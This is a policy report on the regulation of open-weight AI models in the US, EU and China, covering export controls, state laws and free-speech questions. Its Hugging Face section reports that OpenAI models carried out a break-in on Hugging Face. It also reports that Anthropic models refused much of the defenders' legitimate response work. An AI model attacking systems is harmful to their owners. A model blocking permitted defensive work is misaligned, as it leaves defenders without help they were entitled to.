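SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, but it doesn't set a limit on risk. They must also describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, which implies that they may release others. Smaller companies with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP only have to publish a basic report when they release it.

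Few open-weight developers are likely to meet both main conditions, which are annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The start-ups may not earn that much, and Mistral Large 4 probably took about a fifth of that compute. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia earn enough, but their published models would need to cross the compute threshold too.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress appears not to have passed an override as of early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers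 in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI, so the administration may find it harder to get an override passed.

### Whether the laws stop releases

None of the laws in force bans open weights. SB 53 leaves the decision to release weights to the developer, and the RAISE Act will too. Their fines are too small to matter much to a company with $500 million in revenue. But a published safety framework could embarrass a company that ignores it, or help someone who sues the company.

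EU law is more likely to be restraining releases. Its duty to reduce systemic risk binds even companies that reject the code, and that duty is harder to meet when a developer gives up monitoring and access controls by publishing the weights. The required documents and tests cost about the same for open and closed models, so they affect whether to build a model more than whether to open it. The lack of some safeguards that only a closed service can provide, and the risk of a fine if safeguards fail, further discourage open release. Western companies with large sales in Europe have good reason to take that risk seriously. Meta is one of them, and in September it still hadn't decided whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3, though nothing shows that European law caused the hesitation.

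A developer can also try to avoid the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based there, and Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for an earlier planned exclusion. Such exclusions protect the developer better than they protect Europeans, because the files still circulate and criminals ignore the licence.

The law seems to have had little effect since enforcement began. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights within four weeks of 2 August, and Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Amazon all published large models between October and early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator, though, and the law may have led some companies to test more carefully or hold back an unannounced model. GLM-5.3 is the release with the clearest evidence of dangerous ability, but Z.ai has much less to lose in Europe than Meta does.

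## United States federal policy on open weights

No federal law stops an American company from publishing a model's weights, and the last two administrations chose to allow it. In 2026 most of the pressure in Washington was on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. People in the debate often use "ban on open weights" to mean either a rule against publishing weights or a rule against using Chinese models. A rule against publishing would bind Meta, Nvidia and Amazon but not Moonshot. Moonshot would lose some customers under a rule against using Chinese models, but it could still publish.

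The table gives the status of the main federal measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 action plan | Encouraging American open models | In force as policy, binds no company |
| Removal of DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | Military use of Chinese models | In force |
| Government reviews before release | Closed frontier models | In force, voluntary |
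| Licences for chips in overseas data centres | Computing for Chinese developers | In force since 19 November |
| Exclusion of Chinese models from federal contract work | Contractors | Proposed |
| Bill to promote American open models | Companies choosing a model | Proposed |
| Defence bill for 2027 | Chip exports, among much else | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The most advanced AI | Proposed |
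| Blacklisting or sanctions over distillation | Chinese developers | Discussed |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Hosting companies | Discussed |
| Public disclosure of Chinese model use | American businesses | Discussed |
| Extending the reviews to open-weight models | Open-weight developers | Discussed |

### Policy before 2026

In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open weights. The department answered in July 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restrictions, but it didn't rule out future ones. It recommended that the government watch what models could do, judge open releases by their marginal risk, and stay ready to act.

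In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the first export rule on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one, since restricting a model makes little sense when anyone can download a better one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control, similar to the ratchet in OpenAI's test for gpt-oss. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

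The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 described open models as an American asset that could become the standard for business and research worldwide. The administration let developers decide whether to release their models and promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power. It also asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party positions. Since then, the government has continued to favour open weights in general while distrusting Chinese ones.

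### The June order against two closed models

The most drastic federal action of 2026 targeted closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The White House had raised a security flaw that Anthropic considered less serious than the White House did (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

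On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some government organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

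The shutdown may have sent some customers to open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, but it is unclear how many. In November the chairmen of two House committees attributed American companies' use of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, which would have attracted customers even without the shutdown. The shutdown probably did more to strengthen Mistral and Reflection's existing argument that customers need models nobody can switch off.

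The government could also lift the order after 18 days and return things roughly to how they had been. An order against an open-weight model would have to come before its release to have any similar effect.

### A de facto ban on Chinese models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days parts of the Trump administration had revived plans to push Chinese models out of the American market. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes four ideas that the administration had considered in 2025:

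- adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist
- publishing a security warning about them, to discourage American companies
- letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- using powers meant to protect supply chains against Chinese open-weight models

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and people worried about national security had more influence. One source expected "slower and more durable" pressure through procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public campaigns against companies that used Chinese models, rather than an outright ban.

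David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected, writing that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. A reporter told PBS that leaders at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about Chinese models, though they said they wanted a level playing field.

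The administration's public position came to focus on distillation. Kratsios, who had accused Moonshot of copying Fable, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only covert, industrial-scale copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that for such copying, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). This position let the government threaten Moonshot without opposing open weights. Because the official complaint was about how a company trained its model, a Chinese developer that trained a more dangerous model without distillation would have done nothing wrong by that standard.

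Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. More than four months later, it doesn't appear to have blacklisted any developer over distillation or open weights. On 24 November it added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to Megaspeed to its export blacklist, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

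Trade diplomacy may explain the US government's hesitation to add DeepSeek to the Entity List. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported in June that the government had held off while it weighed the risks to trade. A government committee had approved some new listings, but the Commerce Department hadn't published any since October, its longest pause in over a decade.

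### The industry letter

By PPC Land's count, 77 organisations signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the effort. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the list eventually grew to more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

NVIDIA and the other signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights but opposed prohibition, saying that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar ability. They argued that depending on a few closed models is also dangerous, because each is a single point of failure. They asked the government to pay for shared computing and data and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

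OpenAI is the surprising signatory, because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open weights. But OpenAI had also said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness. The letter was also easy to sign because it supports "targeted" measures against unlawful copying of closed models, which covers OpenAI's complaint about distillation, and doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

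### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement saying that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, which could happen whether or not the weights were public. A model trained in secret for the Chinese army might be the most dangerous of all. He also worried that criminals and terrorists would use AI for hacking or biological attacks. In his view, open weights make such attacks more likely, but stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would hardly help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

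Anthropic proposed three measures instead. The first was to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. The second was to deter large-scale distillation, which Amodei said can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. The third was to require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expected wide access to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years at best. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

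Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed products. They also said it was odd for Anthropic to complain about distillation, a standard technique, after paying $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, and all three of its measures could weaken them. But the letter's signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and DoorDash was using Chinese models.

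Amodei's point about American businesses seems right, but he left unclear what happens to an open-weight model that fails the mandatory test. If the developer can't publish a model that fails, and if refusal training counts for little, the rule would ban capable open models above some level of danger, though not open models as a category. That might be a good rule, but people who fear a ban have reason to ask about it. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, which requires China's agreement. A purely American rule would stop American releases while the best open-weight models kept coming from China.

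Tech Policy Press argued that the industry campaign was right to oppose a ban but wrong if it sought to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggested making access to the American market depend on passing tests for hacking, bioweapons and loss of human control. That condition would put pressure on companies that sell a model but do little to deter criminals who download it.

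### The Hugging Face incident

The July debate coincided with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack the week before. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (Sherman 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

Closed American models had attacked Hugging Face, an American company, which first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Anthropic models "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated it as hacking, so the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help with the defense.

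Sacks used the case before OpenAI had admitted its part, writing that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The industry letter makes the same general argument about defenders but doesn't mention the break-in.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence for open weights, because closed developers could solve the problem by giving verified defenders a version that refuses less, as OpenAI later did for its models' most advanced hacking abilities. The advantage of an open model is that defenders don't need approval to use it in an emergency.

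The incident doesn't appear to have changed any policy on open weights. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes White House talks with AI companies about keeping their models under control. The incident probably made those talks more urgent, but they were about closed models, and in early June Trump had already ordered a framework for reviewing frontier models.

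### A review that leaves out released open models

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes the June order as light-touch. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary way for frontier developers to work with the government before releasing a model.

Officials showed the evaluation framework to companies on 4 August. Forlini reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish it. Companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the think tank Brookings concluded that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly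 of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting said they were considering extending the AI framework to open-weight models. The case for doing so is strong on timing alone, because a developer can't fix a problem in an open-weight model after releasing it.

The US government can already test some Chinese models before their weights are published. CAISI and its British counterpart examined Kimi K3 while Moonshot was selling access to it and had not yet released the weights. But they had no power to delay the release, and if a developer publishes the weights the day it launches a model, there is no time to test it first.

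### Warnings and bills in the autumn

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint warning. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Officials had shelved a warning about Chinese developers the year before. The September warning imposes no legal duties, but a company's lawyers would have trouble ignoring it.

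Congress was working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The bill was close to what supporters of open weights had asked for, because it tried to win customers for American models instead of banning Chinese ones.

On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and that Congress later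 spent $5 billion to replace.

The comparison works for detection, since an official would have a harder time finding Chinese models than radio equipment. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. The comparison is weaker for replacement. The chairmen write that replacing a model can take months of work, whereas replacing radio equipment can require years of construction. A company that reaches its model through a standard interface can sometimes switch much faster.

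*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen called for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building up American open models, keeping better records of which models companies run, and penalizing illicit distillation. None of these measures would stop an American developer from publishing model weights. The chairmen also complained that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, and Amazon released Ergo eleven days later.

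The chairmen also describe an attack in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. This looks like the kind of limited disaster after which Scott Alexander expects governments to ban open weights. Two months later the United States hadn't banned any open-weight models, though the victims were in another country. The chairmen's proposals wouldn't have prevented the attack, because they apply only to bidders for federal contracts.

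Two days before the chairmen's report, Reuters described a milder idea in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage companies from using Chinese models, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

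### The defence bill and the superintelligence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because it is almost certain to become law. The 2026 bill, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

The House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December the active dispute was over chips rather than open weights, with lawmakers seeking Trump's approval for stricter export controls on AI chips (Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026). Stricter controls would slow the developers of the best open-weight models even without a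 rule on open weights, but a chip shortage also gives those developers more reason to release their weights.

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would cover models already in use.

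A law against developing a model also prevents an American company from publishing it, so the act could end near-frontier open release in the United States. It would also end the development of closed frontier models. Americans could still download Chinese models unless the government found a way to stop that. The bill has little chance for now because it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

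The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to submit them for federal testing before release. The bill counts publishing a model's weights as a release. Congress hasn't passed it.

### What export controls can reach

Export law mostly stops applying to software and technology once they are published. The Commerce Department's rules exempt them on the reasoning that a foreigner who can already read or download something doesn't need anyone to export it. Khawam argues that controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

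The government's clearest opportunity to block an open-weight release comes before publication. Posting weights on the open internet makes them available to every foreign government, so a letter like the one Anthropic received in June might stop a release if it were sent to Meta or Amazon shortly beforehand. The company could argue that the rules don't restrict publishing, and a court would have to decide. The legal basis for the June letter was itself uncertain, because a customer who uses a hosted model never receives the software. A transfer of the weights would look much more like an ordinary export.

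Export controls would be the quickest way for the government to stop an American open-weight release, but hardly anyone proposes them. According to an essay in Just Security, shutting down American open weights probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. According to another Just Security essay, export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which is incompatible with an open download, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

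Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List restricts what people may send to the company, such as chips, software and technical data, but doesn't by itself forbid downloading models the company has published. Journalists often overstate the effect. Axios, for example, describes blacklisting as effectively cutting off American access to a company's models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu, and Hugging Face still used its model in July 2026. A listing could still make American companies nervous and complicate close cooperation with the developer.

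Sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. They would probably be most effective against developers that charge for their models, including the Chinese developers that started charging hosts in 2026. If Moonshot were sanctioned, a host that owes it a share of revenue couldn't legally pay. Someone who downloads a model under the MIT licence owes the developer nothing and may never contact it, so it is less clear that they would be doing forbidden business.

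### Hosts, contractors and other businesses

The government can regulate hosting companies more easily than it can control copies of a model's weights. Most users of Kimi K3.1 Pro rent it from a hosting company, and the government could order American hosts to stop offering it. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) points out that open weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Users could get copies from Alibaba's download site, a foreign host or each other.

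Making hosts liable for breaches could lead them to drop Chinese models without an explicit ban. Suppose a host earns $20 million a year from Chinese models and estimates a 1% yearly chance of a breach. If a breach would cost it $500 million, the expected cost is $5 million a year, and it keeps the models. If a breach would cost it $5 billion, the expected cost is $50 million a year, and it drops them. Nobody can guarantee that a model contains no hidden flaw, so the guarantee that officials discussed in 2025 would have been even harder for hosts to accept.

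Such a rule also needs a legal basis. The President can direct federal agencies by executive order, but he needs authority from Congress to bind private companies. The most likely source is the Commerce Department's powers over technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 the department used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, though it didn't penalise people who kept using copies they already had.

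Procurement rules are easier to defend legally, because the government may decide what it buys and set conditions for its suppliers. Their effects could be quite broad. A contractor whose programmers use Cursor might have to find out whether it uses a Chinese model, and might decide that avoiding such tools is cheaper.

All these rules affect law-abiding companies most. That makes sense if the concern is dependence on China, hidden flaws or lost sales for American developers. But the rules do very little to stop criminals, who can download a model and run it on their own or rented machines.

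### Free speech

A law requiring American developers to get permission before publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get a licence before they speak.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system violated the freedom of speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

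In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law regulated what the program did. Under that approach, a court can uphold a restriction that serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because no person writes them and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. The stronger arguments for protection are that publishing weights communicates research and that researchers need them to study how models work. No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are protected. A law limited to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, with quick decisions and a right of appeal, would have a much better chance of surviving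 a challenge than a ban on all models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

Restrictions on foreign models raise a different issue, because a foreign company such as Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in Beijing, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from other countries. Congress has also barred the President from using his emergency economic powers, on which most sanctions depend, to block "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that limit when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. It is also unclear whether model weights count as informational materials.

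The government won the later TikTok case in January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it. The Court relied mainly on the app's collection of data on millions of Americans. That reasoning applies to a chatbot that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, but it applies poorly to downloaded weights, because a company that runs them on its own machines sends nothing back to China. The government would instead have to argue that the models have hidden flaws or could be misused, and the misuse argument applies equally to American weights of the same ability.

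Even the disclosure plan might end up in court. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule requiring companies to say on their websites when their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in Congo. The judges objected to making companies condemn their own products. A statement such as "our customer service agent uses Qwen" is more neutral and would probably be easier to defend, though the officials behind the plan apparently want the disclosures to embarrass companies.

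The federal government's legally safest options therefore do the least to prevent misuse. It can choose its own suppliers with little legal risk, but that doesn't keep a model from an attacker. Blocking an American release could keep a dangerous model off the internet, but only if nobody else has published one as capable. By December 2026 Chinese developers had published models that capable, so a ban on American weights would have denied attackers very little.

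## China's draft export controls on AI models

The Chinese government can stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights, which no American rule on weights can do. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including those behind the largest models, to China's list of restricted exports. Under the draft, publishing a new model's weights can count as an export, but officials would approve it almost automatically.

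### The talks and Xi's speech

Chinese officials had been holding closed-door talks since June about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. A July Reuters report, cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), added that the talks covered unreleased models. The ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*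 (2026).

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called on his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed to open weights.

Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Openness was the first of four views Xi set out, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

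Three months later, the commerce ministry used nearly the same phrases to explain its draft. Its official Q&A lists keeping AI technology secure and controllable as the first reason for the controls, and encouraging open source and sharing as the second. The order of these reasons doesn't prove much, since a ministry announcing export controls would naturally start with the reason for control.

### What the draft would control

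China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published the draft with the science ministry as Announcement No. 48. The draft would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

The ministries have revised this catalogue several times since 2001. The July 2025 revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) takes this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in those methods. That explanation fits AI models less well, because the best Chinese models still trail the American frontier.

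The table lists the AI items that matter most for published models.

| Subject | Prohibited | Needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Large models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
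| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Other agents above set levels of performance |
| Size and ability | None reported | Models that meet any one of three tests |

China's data security law distinguishes "important data" from "core data", which is more sensitive. An agent needs a licence if, for example, it can split a task into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or use at least 200 outside tools. Each of these criteria also includes a minimum success rate. The draft also restricts some chip designs and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

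### Three tests, any one of which is enough

Let *C* be a model's training compute in FLOP, *N* its number of parameters, and *r* its place in the world rankings. A company needs a licence to export the model's technology if

*C* ≥ 10²⁶ or *N* ≥ 2 × 10¹² or *r* ≤ 10.

A model's rank is its position on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex.

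The compute test probably covers few Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. The parameter test covers more, because Chinese developers build very large models that use a small part of their parameters for each token, which keeps the compute low.

In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, Rong applies the tests to four models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong considers it one of the world's top ten models, which would meet the third test. This is Rong's interpretation, and the ministry hasn't named any models.

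A developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping its model to 1.9 trillion parameters. The rank test is harder to avoid, but also harder to apply. American companies release so many versions that they could fill the top ten by themselves, leaving even the best Chinese model outside it unless the ranking counts each company once. A developer that publishes weights on launch day would also have to guess its model's rank from its own results, because there would be no public ranking yet.

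None of the three tests measures how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.3 has hacking ability but is well under the size limit, though it might still be controlled if it ranks highly or falls under the separate items on hacking.

### Selling access and publishing weights

The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that offers a restricted model abroad through an API, an app or a website doesn't export the technology, so it needs no licence. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, though the company gets an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud.

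In June, the American government took the opposite view of hosted models and treated foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 as an export. The Chinese approach slightly favours closed models over open ones, because a developer can sell access to a restricted model worldwide without a licence but needs one to give the weights away.

What that developer has to do depends on when the weights come out:

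1. If they are already public, the rule doesn't apply. The exclusion covers technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.
2. If they come out after the new catalogue takes effect, and the model is restricted, the developer needs a licence. The ministry promises an automatic one and describes the process as basically "export on filing".
3. If they come out before then, the developer has to register the export first. This duty took effect on 16 October, the day the ministries published the draft.

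财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that the rule excludes past open releases, while future ones get automatic licences. So the exclusion for public technology covers Kimi K3 but not its successors.

Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exports that have started but not finished also count. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then states the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

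That form suits a sale to a known buyer, but a free download has no price and no single recipient or destination. An open licence still permits use abroad, so it seems to fall under the licensing case. At least one developer has registered an open release.

What counts as open source is less clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro is released under the permissive MIT licence, and Rong considers it fully in the public domain. Moonshot's custom licence for Kimi K3 gives users fewer rights, though Rong expects officials to treat the published version the same way.

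### The path of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, on 40 trillion tokens. The training compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of China's compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

| Stage | What the company does | What an official could do |
|---|---|---|
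| Before launch | Decides whether the model is restricted or prohibited | Dispute the answer |
| Launch | Sells access to foreign customers | Nothing under this rule |
| Filing under the interim rule | Registers the open release | Ask questions or press the company to wait |
| Filing under the final catalogue | Applies for an automatic licence | Refuse the automatic route and require a full review |
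| Publication | Uploads the weights | Punish the company, but not recall the copies |

Under the interim rule, the company tells the government about the release but doesn't need its approval. To stop the release, officials would have to use other powers or informal pressure, which would be risky for a Chinese company to ignore.

Once the catalogue is final, the official could insist on the ordinary licence. China's regulations give the authorities 30 working days to review a restricted technology and, after the exporter signs a contract, another 15 to issue the licence. Those nine weeks or so would extend a four-month lag behind the frontier to about six months. An open release involves no contract, so a company required to get this licence might not know how to complete the process.

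The first stage gives the official the most power. The whole model would be prohibited if the company had trained it on core data, and could be prohibited if officials decided that it contained technology for generating malicious code. An automatic licence presumably wouldn't help in either case, because nobody can get a licence to export a prohibited technology. It isn't clear whether the ministries would apply the malicious-code item to a general model that is good at hacking or only to specialised tools, which matters more for a model like GLM-5.3 than the two-trillion limit does.

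### The first registrations and what followed

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly. It said the two companies had also completed their open releases and overseas licensing (*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an English version with the wording that the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which makes registration sound like permission. The Chinese text doesn't mention any grant of rights, and Token Runner points out that registering isn't the same as getting a licence.

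Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The only evidence for DeepSeek is the state-linked account.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it is well over the two-trillion limit. Moonshot published its weights 19 days after the registration rule took effect. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered, but the rule didn't prevent the release or delay it for long.

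The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. It isn't clear whether the ministries have since adopted a final catalogue, or whether any developer has delayed a release because of the rule. The ministries proposed the battery items in January 2025 and adopted them in July, and the revision before that took almost a year. If the AI items take as long, they would become final between about May and October 2027, and companies would keep registering until then.

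### A routine filing or the means to stop a release

The ministry calls the revision routine and says companies will still be able to export the vast majority of AI technologies freely. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) expect little disruption, since companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. These are official or state-run sources with an interest in calming foreign customers, but the quick registrations and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro support their claims.

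The draft's history also gives some support to the routine reading. In a Yuyuan Tantian article, two lawyers who took part in the discussions said the ministries had changed some AI items in response to companies' concerns. The article also defends open weights on safety grounds, arguing that testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so publishing weights lets many more researchers and governments look for problems. A government preparing to end open release would have little reason to let that argument circulate through state-linked media.

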